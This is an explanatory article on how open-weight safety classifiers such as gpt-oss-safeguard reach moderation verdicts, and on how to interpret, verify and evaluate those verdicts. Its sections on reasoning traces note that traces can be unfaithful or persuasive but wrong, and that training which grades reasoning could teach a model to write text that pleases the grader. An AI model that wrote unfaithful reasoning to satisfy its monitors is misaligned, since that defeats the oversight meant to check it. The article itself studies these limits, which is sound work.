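# Transparency of safety-classifier decisions in open-weight models

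## What a safety classifier is and which parts of it can be published

A safety classifier, which researchers also call a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed. The content may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a forum post. The policy is the set of written rules the classifier applies, and the verdict is the label it gives to a piece of content.

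Most safety classifiers return only a label or a score. Some developers have released classifiers that anyone can download and that write out their reasoning before each verdict. An outsider with suitable hardware can run such a model on a disputed post and read the reasons it gives. How much this reveals about a real moderation decision depends on the rest of the system, which contains much more than one model. The operator can publish some parts of the system and keep others private.

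### Where a classifier sits

The operator of a chatbot can place a classifier before the main model to screen prompts, or after it to screen replies before they reach the user. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on both tasks and on screening the intermediate reasoning that many current chatbots write before they reply. In its example, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security, and the chatbot refuses, but its reasoning has already described ways to conceal the spray. Classifiers can also write reasoning before they give a verdict, and "reasoning trace" here refers only to the classifier's reasoning.

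On a social platform, a safety classifier may check users' posts instead of guarding a larger model. It runs as posts arrive or later in batches, and its verdicts go to a filter, a ranking system or a queue for human moderators.

Classifiers often work in layers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company does this for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall (they catch nearly all the relevant content but also raise many false alarms) pick out content in the domain, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. For image generation and for Sora 2, a video generator, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. Elsewhere it sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds a problem. In some launches, this kind of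 reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

If the small classifier allows a message, the reasoning model never receives it, so anyone trying to trace that decision will have no reasoning trace to read.

### Two designs

The small classifiers in OpenAI's arrangement belong to the older design. A developer collects thousands of examples, people label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces the labels. The model is never given the policy and, as OpenAI explains, has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. These classifiers are quick, cheap to run and often accurate. But changing the policy requires retraining, and inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal the rule the classifier learned. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a family of open classifiers from a team at Alibaba, adds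 that an analyst can't tell from the label alone whether the model recognised a real risk or picked up a spurious correlation in its training data.

A classifier of the newer design takes both the policy text and the content as input each time it runs, and reasons about how the policy applies to the content. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy text. *LPG* (2026) notes that the model must work through a possibly long policy, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them, which is slow when done in words. This design may also be less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform one that reasons directly from the policy, and recommends the older method for some of the more complex risks.

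The main difference for transparency is where the rule is stored. The older design stores it in the parameters, where outsiders can test it by experiment but cannot read it. In the newer design, the rule is a page or two of written policy, and the parameters hold a general ability to apply whatever policy the classifier is given. Publishing the parameters of a policy-reading classifier alone therefore does not show how a particular platform would treat a particular post.

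OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which come with built-in definitions of unsafe content, "prebaked". *YuFeng-XGuard* also starts with a built-in list of 28 risk categories, but an operator can add or redefine categories with an instruction at run time.

### The running case: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes on 29 October 2025, as a research preview. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time. It fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's download page for the model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active. Both handle text only. The Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use, and OpenAI's usage policy for the gpt-oss models also applies.

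The model takes two inputs, a policy and the content to classify. Suppose a gaming forum wants to find posts about cheating, which is one of OpenAI's examples. The forum's operator writes a policy with instructions, definitions, a description of what does and does not violate the rule, and a few short borderline examples. The policy goes into the system message, which normally carries an operator's instructions to a chatbot. The post goes into the user message.

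The classifier returns a reasoning trace and a verdict in separate channels. The operator chooses the verdict's format, which can be a bare 0 or 1, a label with the rule number, or a longer record with several rule numbers, a confidence level and a rationale of one or two sentences. OpenAI recommends asking the model to decide first and then briefly justify its decision. The rationale is therefore a different text from the reasoning trace, and an auditor who receives "the model's explanation" from a platform should ask which of the two it is.

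The confidence field needs similar care because the model generates the word "high" there as it does any other word. Mozilla.ai's documentation for the model, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, notes that it gives a discrete verdict and no calibrated probability, so Mozilla.ai's software leaves the numerical score empty. If the software can't find a verdict in the output, it treats the content as failing the check. A platform that logs only the final result could therefore record a parsing failure as a violation.

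The result can also depend on the reasoning effort, which the operator can set to low, medium (the default) or high. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) did best in early testing, though the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies into one prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Anyone who wants to reproduce a verdict therefore needs a full decision record: the content, the policy version, the model version, the settings, the reasoning trace and the verdict.

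OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, its internal tool. It trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgment matched that of human experts. OpenAI does not give a full account of how it trained the released models. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that they started from the gpt-oss models, that further training taught them to reason from a supplied policy, and that this training added no biological or cybersecurity data. OpenAI also trained them on examples of conflicting messages, so that they follow the system message over a developer's message and a developer's message over a user's. The released models probably learned from expert judgments in much the same way as Safety Reasoner,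 but the documents do not confirm this. They are also not copies of the internal tool, which scored somewhat differently in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI did not directly optimise the reasoning traces of the released models. There is a good case for this choice, because direct optimisation could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases whoever grades it. But it also means that nothing in training directly corrected the traces. OpenAI warns that they can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

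The rest of the technical report is less useful to an auditor than its title suggests, because only two of its ten results tables measure classification. The other eight give results for the models as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against but cannot prevent once the models are public.

### The parts that can be published separately

A developer or platform that promises a "transparent" classifier may mean any of seven things. The table lists each one with what is public for gpt-oss-safeguard.

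| Part | What it is | For gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's trained parameters | Anyone can download them |
| Policy | The written rules | Each operator supplies its own; OpenAI has released a set on teen safety |
| Thresholds and routing | The scores at which a platform acts, and the rules that send content to one classifier, to another or to a person | Each operator sets its own; OpenAI outlines its internal routing without giving thresholds |
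| Training data | The examples that shaped the weights | Not public |
| Reference labels | Labels that human experts assign under the same policy, against which an evaluator scores the verdicts | OpenAI gives scores on an internal set and on two public ones |
| Verdicts | The labels given in real cases | Each operator holds its own |
| Reasoning traces | The text written before each verdict | Whoever runs the model receives them; OpenAI does not intend them for general users |

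The policy row shows that a classifier's parts can be published separately. OpenAI included no policy set of its own in the gpt-oss-safeguard weights and offered one on teen safety almost five months after releasing them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced these policies in March. They are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and cover six areas, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies, so someone who has both the weights and these policies still lacks the full set of rules that OpenAI applies in its own products.

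Routing is easy to overlook because it is ordinary software. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, offers an open-source rules engine called Osprey that can call the model only on ambiguous cases. According to OpenAI, Osprey logs the rule that called the model, along with the policy category and rationale the model returned. A platform could publish figures from such a log without publishing any user's post.

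Training data can matter even when the weights are public. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes how larger language models wrote both the risk labels and the rationales for its data, and a second model checked them. No human experts took part in the main labelling step. Some of the new labels reversed the original ones because the source datasets had followed different safety standards. The team removed some of these conflicting samples, amounting to about 10% of the data. It would be very hard to discover this removal from the weights alone.

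A developer can also publish documentation and withhold the model. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with a classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material in images. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that vetted organisations can use the classifier through OpenAI's API. It returns risk scores that help reviewers decide which images to examine first. The public gets a model card, which describes the classifier's architecture, definitions, data, training, evaluation and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

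Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, single out the breakdown by demographic group. The main detection signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. Outsiders could hardly have found this gap from the weights alone, because testing for it requires images that are illegal to possess in most countries. OpenAI had access to such material through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. The published error rates are probably more useful to the public than this classifier's weights would be. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI did nearly the reverse, releasing a model that anyone can test but publishing only a few aggregate scores.

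### Open-weight and open-source

Much of the writing about gpt-oss-safeguard describes it as open-source. OpenAI's user guide calls it "an open source model with open weights", and ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* uses the phrase "open source weights". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, weights count as open-source only if they come with the code used to derive them and information about the training data. The organization's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* separates open access (the model is publicly available) from open weights (the trained parameters are accessible), and reserves "open source" for releases that also include code, data and suitable licensing.

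By that standard gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight. The Apache licence gives broad rights over the released files, but the release includes neither the training code nor an account of the expert-labelled data. A moderator rarely needs either to run or adapt the classifier, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* accepts that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. These omissions matter more in an audit. If the model keeps misjudging posts in some dialect, an auditor with the weights can show that this happens, but cannot check whether the experts' labels already contained the error.

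ROOST stresses that the open-weight release can never be withdrawn or rolled back. Unlike someone who only has access through a company's interface, a researcher who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun the same model years later, whatever OpenAI uses in its own products by then.

### Other open classifiers, by what they return

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are the best-known open classifiers that return only a label. *ConsisGuard* (2026) groups them with WildGuard, Aegis and MD-Judge, and contrasts this group with newer models that write a rationale before the final decision. Wu and colleagues tested four generations of Llama Guard, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters, so a platform that reports using "Llama Guard" has not specified which model it uses.

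GuardReasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard reason before they answer, as does DynaGuard when the operator switches on its reasoning mode. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in the first token, uses that token's probability as a confidence score, and explains the verdict only if asked. This saves time, but the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict, because a language model writes from left to right.

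Several systems from the second half of 2026 explain their decisions in different ways. ARBITER, the 8-billion-parameter model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), returns a label, a reasoning trace and the phrases in the content that count as evidence. Two unrelated systems are named AdaGuard. The September system (*AdaGuard*, 2026) applies user-defined policies and returns a verdict, the relevant rule and an explanation, but its evaluation checks only the verdict and the rule. The October system (*AdaGuard*, 2026) also takes its policies at run time but writes out reasoning for only some of them.

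LR-GUARD departs furthest from a written trace. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes how it was trained to reason in compact internal representations instead of text and turn them into readable prose on request. When it handles one prompt at a time, it runs about 19 times as fast as the teacher model whose written reasoning it learned from. But training rewarded prose that resembles the teacher's, and that resemblance is weak evidence of how LR-GUARD reached its own verdict.

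As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. *AdaGuard*, an October paper, still used the 2025 release as a baseline, alongside DynaGuard and several label-only models.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) introduces LeanGuard, an open classifier with 395 million parameters that outputs only a label, in a single pass and without reasoning. The paper reports that LeanGuard matches much larger reasoning classifiers and costs about a hundredth as much to run, but acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show the benefit of reasoning. If the result holds on harder benchmarks, accuracy will no longer justify the expense of a reasoning classifier, and the main reasons to use one will be support for flexible policies and what readers can learn from its reasoning trace.

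## Reading a decision, and why reading it does not verify it

A reasoning trace is probably most useful to the person who wrote the policy, because it can show where the wording is ambiguous. It is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, or that the stated reasons led to it.

### An invented decision record

Suppose the gaming forum from the earlier example bans posts that help players cheat. A player asks how the game's anti-cheat software detects aimbots, which are programs that aim on a player's behalf. This record is invented.

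| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | "How does the anti-cheat know someone is running an aimbot? Does it scan memory or just watch how you aim?" |
| Policy, version 1 | "Posts must not help players cheat. Return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise." |
| Model and settings | Classifier release A, medium reasoning effort |
| Reasoning trace | "The user asks how the anti-cheat detects aimbots. They do not offer a cheat or ask for one. The policy bans posts that help players cheat but does not define 'help'. An answer that describes what the software scans could help a cheater avoid it. On a broad reading, the post is a violation." |
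| Verdict | 1 |

The trace exposes two gaps in the policy that a bare label of 1 would not have revealed. The policy doesn't define "help", so the classifier had to choose between a narrow reading, on which a post must supply a cheat or instructions, and a broad one that includes anything a cheater could use. The policy also doesn't address requests. The post contains no information about the anti-cheat software, and the trace reaches a violation only by considering what somebody might write in reply.

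OpenAI's user guide, written with ROOST, advises policy writers against words such as "generally" and "usually". Where rules conflict, the policy should state which one wins, and where a case is ambiguous, it should provide a route to manual review. The guide also recommends stating the output format near the top and repeating it just before the examples. The forum's developer rewrites the policy along these lines:

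- Instructions: Return a label and a rule number. The labels are 1 (violation), 0 (allowed) and R (send to a moderator).
- Definition: To help players cheat is to give or request a cheat, a seller of cheats, or steps for avoiding detection.
- Violations: C1, the post gives or requests a cheat or a seller of cheats. C2, the post gives or requests steps for avoiding detection.
- Allowed: A1, the post asks or explains in general terms how detection works. A2, the post reports a suspected cheater.
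- Review: R1, the post may be requesting steps for avoiding detection, but the request is unclear.
- Precedence: C1 and C2 override all other rules.
- Output: Label and rule number only.
- Examples: "Why did last night's patch ban so many accounts?" is 0, A1. "Which settings stop the scanner finding my aimbot?" is 1, C2.

A real policy would have more examples (the guide's template specifies four to six). OpenAI's teen-safety policy on dangerous challenges has a good borderline pair. Asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is allowed, but asking where to buy it "to try the challenge" is a violation. The forum's developer leaves the disputed post out of the examples because, if it were included, a rerun would show only that the classifier can match a post to its own copy.

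The developer reruns the post with the same classifier and settings, and the verdict is 0, A1. The new trace reads: "The user asks what the anti-cheat scans. A1 allows general questions about how detection works. The user does not request a cheat, a seller or steps for avoiding detection, so C1 and C2 do not apply."

The edit changed the verdict, but the rerun doesn't establish that the missing definition caused the original verdict. The developer also added examples, a review route and a rule that fits this post almost exactly. To isolate the definition's effect, the developer would have to add only the definition to version 1 and run both versions several times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Rerunning older posts to see which other verdicts change would also be sensible. Some of those changes may be unwelcome, because Rule A1 lets cheat writers,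 as well as curious players, ask what the anti-cheat software scans.

### What developers gain

With many records, the developer can look for words that repeatedly cause difficulty in the traces, and for cases where models disagree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when vision-language models, which process images as well as text, applied complex moderation policies, their disagreements largely reflected different interpretations of the same policy rather than random variation. A developer could therefore run two classifiers on the same posts and read the traces wherever the verdicts differ. The paper's benchmark has no labels from expert moderators, though, so this method can locate a disputed rule but can't show which interpretation a professional would choose.

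OpenAI's guide recommends running a draft policy through the classifier before launch to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. This would help with its own sample policy on spam, which defines severity levels SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4 and tells the classifier to lower the severity by one level in unclear cases. An unclear post at SP2 would drop to SP1, which the policy does not define. A human reviewer would probably pick SP0. A classifier might do that too, or might return a label that the platform's software doesn't recognise, and the trace would help the developer find out why.

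Traces also help developers sort errors by cause. Suppose the forum's classifier wrongly allows five posts. The first trace treats the name of a cheat as an item in the game. The second leaves out C2. The third concludes that the post is a violation, but the classifier still outputs 0. The fourth depends on a phrase that the policy leaves open. In the fifth, the reasoning looks right and the human label looks wrong. The developer might try a higher reasoning effort for the skipped rule and a new definition for the open phrase, but neither would correct a bad human label.

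The format of the trace can make this sorting easier. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for text and images, describes traces with a fixed structure that contain a summary of the content, one comparison for each active rule, and a conclusion. A skipped rule is easy to see in this structure, whereas in free prose the reader has to notice that something is missing. Any sorting by trace is provisional, however, because it assumes that the trace accurately describes what went wrong.

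In an appeal, the record gives both sides something specific to argue about. If the forum had removed the player's post under version 1, the player could object that asking a question helps nobody cheat. The moderator would see from the trace that the classifier had based the violation on a hypothetical reply, and could restore the post for that reason. The person deciding the appeal would still have to make a judgment. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that users must be able to contest moderation decisions and that language models cannot take responsibility for them, so the models should only assist human deliberation. Whether the player should see the raw trace depends on what else it might disclose.

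The last gain is faster revision, since the forum's developer changed the rule without retraining anything. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it launches new models, often starting with stricter policies, which Safety Reasoner applies, and adjusting them as it learns about the risks in production. The user guide suggests comparing alternative definitions on live traffic.

Neumann and colleagues accept that editing a sentence is quick but point out that drafting, evaluating and trialling the new wording still take time. They recommend sensitivity analyses, which measure how much the model's judgments shift when the prompt changes. They also worry that communities will start rewording their rules to suit the model's misreadings, until the guidelines contain only what the model can apply. Their paper argues this without an experiment, but the forum's revision shows how it could begin. The forum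 wrote its new definition of "help" for the classifier, since a volunteer who had moderated there for years would have known what the word meant. The definition may also make the rule clearer to players, if the forum publishes it.

### Interpretation and verification

ROOST's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard claims that the model "can explain why it has made the moderation decisions it has" because it is a reasoning model. OpenAI's guide makes much the same claim. The developer actually receives text that the model generated before its verdict. Interpreting that text means identifying the rule, the reading of the rule, and the facts about the post that it gives as reasons. This was enough for the developer to find the gap in version 1.

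Verification means checking whether the verdict and the reasons hold up. It involves four separate questions.

| Question | Term | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict correct under the policy? | Correctness | The verdict with a reference label from human experts |
| Does the trace apply the right rule to the content correctly? | Policy grounding | The trace with the policy and the content |
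| Does the verdict follow from the trace? | Decision entailment | The verdict with the trace |
| Did the reasoning in the trace produce the verdict? | Faithfulness | The trace with evidence of what drove the verdict inside the model |

*ConsisGuard* defines the terms "policy grounding" and "decision entailment". The grounding score depends on the policy, the content and the written rationale, while the entailment score depends only on the rationale and the decision. A decision can therefore follow from its rationale even when the rationale misquotes the policy. Neither score uses information from inside the model, so a rationale could score well on both and still be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision.

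A careful reader can answer some of these questions from the record. If the policy settles the case, the trace applies every relevant rule correctly, and the verdict follows from the trace, then the verdict is correct under the policy. But to check that the trace applies every relevant rule correctly, the reader has to read the post and the policy and decide what the rules require. By then the reader has judged the case independently and used the trace mainly as a checklist.

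Faithfulness is different because a single record cannot settle it, however carefully it is read. The order of the text can show that an explanation did not produce a verdict, as it does for YuFeng-XGuard. *SingGuard*'s classifier begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, in its slower mode, then writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. The reasoning cannot have produced the opening word, but it may have shaped the final answer, and the system's training includes a stage meant to refine when reasoning should revise the initial decision. An auditor should therefore ask which of the two judgments the platform acted on. In gpt-oss-safeguard, the trace comes before the verdict and could have produced it, but researchers have measured cases in which a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove its answer.

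In another invented record, all four checks fail even though the trace reads well. Under version 2 of the forum's policy, someone posts: "Who sells an aimbot that the new anti-cheat can't see?" The trace reads: "The post concerns how the anti-cheat detects aimbots. A1 allows general questions about detection. However, the user also mentions a seller, and it is unclear whether they intend to buy. Because the intent is ambiguous, R1 applies." The verdict is 0.

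The correct verdict is 1, because the post asks for a seller of cheats, which C1 prohibits outright. The trace cites rules, mentions a complication and reaches a cautious conclusion, but it misapplies the policy, because R1 covers only unclear requests for ways to avoid detection. The verdict of 0 doesn't follow from the trace either, because R1 sends a post to a moderator and 0 allows it. A moderator who doesn't remember what R1 requires could easily miss this. Suppose the developer then replaces "anti-cheat" with "detection software" throughout a batch of similar posts, and the verdicts change to 1. This would show that the choice of word was affecting the verdict, though nothing in the trace suggests that it mattered.

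A classifier could pass all four checks while enforcing a bad rule. If the forum banned all criticism of the game's publisher, the classifier might find every critical post, cite the right clause and report its reasons faithfully. Neumann and colleagues argue that technical evaluation of a prompt cannot provide a community with disclosure, agency or accountability, which have to come from how people make and contest the rules.

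### How explanations affect human reviewers

Platforms often rely on human reviewers to catch the classifier's mistakes. Explanations should help reviewers notice when the classifier's reasons make no sense, but experiments over several years suggest that explanations also often make people more willing to accept advice, including when it is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the standard early study, reports experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted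 words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, participants scored 89% when shown only the AI's confidence and 88% with an explanation of its preferred answer. Explaining the preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and test questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone correctly answered the items the AI got wrong, which may have made its errors easier to spot.

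Studies of language models have found similar effects. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) reported that explanations from GPT-3, now a very old model, could lead evaluators to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. Evaluators also rated the explanations fluent, persuasive and logically sound. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants spent significantly more time on a question when they had sources to check, especially if the model's answer was wrong.

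These experiments mostly used explanations written for a reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested raw reasoning traces. The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each judged whether eight AI answers were correct, four of which were. The questions were difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, so participants would struggle to check the answers themselves.

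| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of correctness. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

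Participants also rated whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Yet the published rates imply that the answers were right about 55% of the time when participants found the trace helpful and 44% of the time when they didn't. Participants treated a helpful-looking trace as strong evidence of a correct answer, though it was only weak evidence.

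Content moderation differs from exam problems in that a reviewer can usually understand the post and look up the rule. In a study closer to this setting, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social-media feed and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. The participants were ordinary users recruited online, not moderators. A third worked without AI help, a third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

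When the advice was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides took longer, with a median of about 236 seconds compared with 204. Plausible mistakes misled people most, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a post that broke the one on hate speech. These mistakes resemble a safety classifier's trace citing a neighbouring rule.

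The experiment can't show how much of this came from the rationale, because the single-suggestion screen also highlighted an answer and the balanced screen did not. Balanced arguments did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports, nor did they make participants more restrained. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of the balanced group chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of the single-suggestion group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

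The best evidence against general alarm about explanations comes from professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third appeared with the general rule they supposedly broke, and a third had coloured tags on the relevant words, marking for example the target of the abuse and a dehumanising comparison. The tags cut the average decision time by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general rule made no difference to speed.

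Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even where the researchers had planted errors. In each condition, 10% of the posts violated the policy but carried a wrong explanation. These posts were a weak test, because a moderator who trusted the explanation would still reach the right verdict. Another 10% did not violate the policy, so trusting the explanation would lead to a mistake, but accuracy did not drop significantly on those either. The moderators were experienced staff making yes-or-no decisions, and most of the explanations they saw came from human annotation. None of these studies gave professional moderators the free-text trace of a reasoning classifier.

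*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 50 participants judged disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform, some with suggestions and some without. The suggestions were of high quality and came from real moderators' judgments, but the researchers told participants that an AI had made them. Participants without suggestions showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but amplified one and introduced another. The study tested suggestions as a whole, so it offers little guidance on explanations, but it does show that good advice can improve moderation on average and still make some judgments worse.

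Together, the studies suggest that people resist a bad explanation when they can judge the item without it. Snapchat's staff could do that, and it seems the people reading book reviews could too. A volunteer moderator in their first week with a new cheating policy is probably closer to the participants in the German experiment. A fluent trace will seem most helpful to a moderator like this.

What the reviewer sees first therefore matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten forms of assistance at Google DeepMind for people checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from AI responses. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised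 overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Showing the raters only search results and quoted evidence for those sentences raised it further, to 91.3%. Adding the AI's explanation, label and confidence led to over-reliance. In moderation, the equivalent evidence would be the relevant rule and words from the post, much like the tags that made Snapchat's moderators faster. Moderators could record a judgment before seeing the verdict and trace. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to make an initial decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance.

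As the raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that steered them most strongly towards an answer began to make them less accurate. A forum that tests its review screen on new volunteers would need to repeat the test once they know the policy well.

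## Checking whether the verdicts are correct

To find out how often a classifier is right, an evaluator needs correct labels that don't come from the classifier or its reasoning trace. For the gaming forum, people who know the cheating rules can label a sample of posts, and the evaluator can then compare their labels with the verdicts. Most of the work is in choosing and labeling the sample, and later calculations can't correct for a badly drawn one.

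### Fixing the policy and drawing the sample

Before testing, the evaluator chooses the policy version, model release, reasoning effort and output format, and keeps them the same until the test is over. The question about how the anti-cheat works was a violation under version 1 of the forum's policy but is allowed under version 2, so labels from one version can't be used to score verdicts from the other.

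The evaluator also decides in advance how to count outputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Version 2 allows R, which sends a post to a moderator, and the classifier may also refuse to answer or return text that the software can't parse. Each of these outcomes should have its own row in the results, because dropping them would make a classifier that fails mainly on difficult posts look better than it is.

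Outsiders may not be able to see the full policy. The social network Bluesky publishes its community guidelines but not the rules its human moderators follow. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tests models on Bluesky posts using the public guidelines combined with rules from Hive, a service that applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Its results therefore measure agreement with a policy reconstructed from public material.

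The sample must include content that the classifier allowed. Moderators mostly see flagged posts and appeals, so a test set from their queue contains few posts that the classifier wrongly allowed. The table shows how much this matters on the Bluesky benchmark, ModerationBench, which has four sets of 1,000 posts. It gives results for Bluesky's own moderation system and for gemma4, an open-weight general-purpose model that received the reconstructed policy.

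| Set of posts | Share that violate | Bluesky's recall | gemma4's recall | gemma4's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 12% | 67% | 42% |
| Already flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Unflagged, but similar to flagged posts | 34.6% | 0% | 88% | 75% |
| From verified organisations | 0% | – | – | – |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Bluesky's scores of 100% and 0% follow from how the researchers chose those posts, and only the random set represents ordinary traffic. Someone who tested Bluesky's system only on posts it had flagged would conclude that it misses nothing, but it missed about seven in eight of the violating posts in the random set.

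In the last row, Gemma4 flagged none of the posts from verified organisations, which include news outlets and universities. Yet its results on random posts imply that it wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of the permitted ones. Posts from such organisations rarely resemble violations, so flagging none of them is weak evidence of how a classifier will treat ordinary users.

### Labelling the sample

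The labellers should see the policy, the post and whatever context a moderator would have, but not the verdict or the trace. Several of the experiments described earlier found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. If that happened here, the reference labels would repeat the classifier's mistakes and the test would count them as correct.

At least two people should label each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements. ModerationBench used this arrangement, with the paper's co-authors as labellers. The two first-round labellers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

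κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when violations are rare. Two people who each flag 3% of posts at random will agree on about 94% of them, because both leave most posts unflagged, but their kappa will be zero. A kappa of 0.813 means that the labellers' agreement was about 81% of the way from chance to perfect. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.786 for three people who labelled chatbot responses to nine kinds of attack under a single safety policy.

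Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and sometimes because the policy can be read in two ways. The third labeller's vote produces a single label in both cases, which hides the difference, so the evaluator should also keep the original labels. Suppose the forum's labellers initially disagree on 40 of 400 posts, and the classifier's verdict differs from the final label on 30 posts, 20 of which are among those 40. The classifier is then wrong on 10 of the 360 clear posts, or just under 3%, and on half of the disputed ones. A different classifier might fix the errors on clear posts, but fixing those on disputed posts probably requires a clearer policy, since the forum's own experts could not agree on what it required.

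### Base rates

The evaluator can use the labels to compute recall (the share of violating posts that the classifier flags), the false-positive rate (the share of permitted posts that it flags) and precision (the share of flagged posts that are violating). The first two describe the classifier's performance on violating and permitted posts separately. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are.

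Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% violate the policy. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

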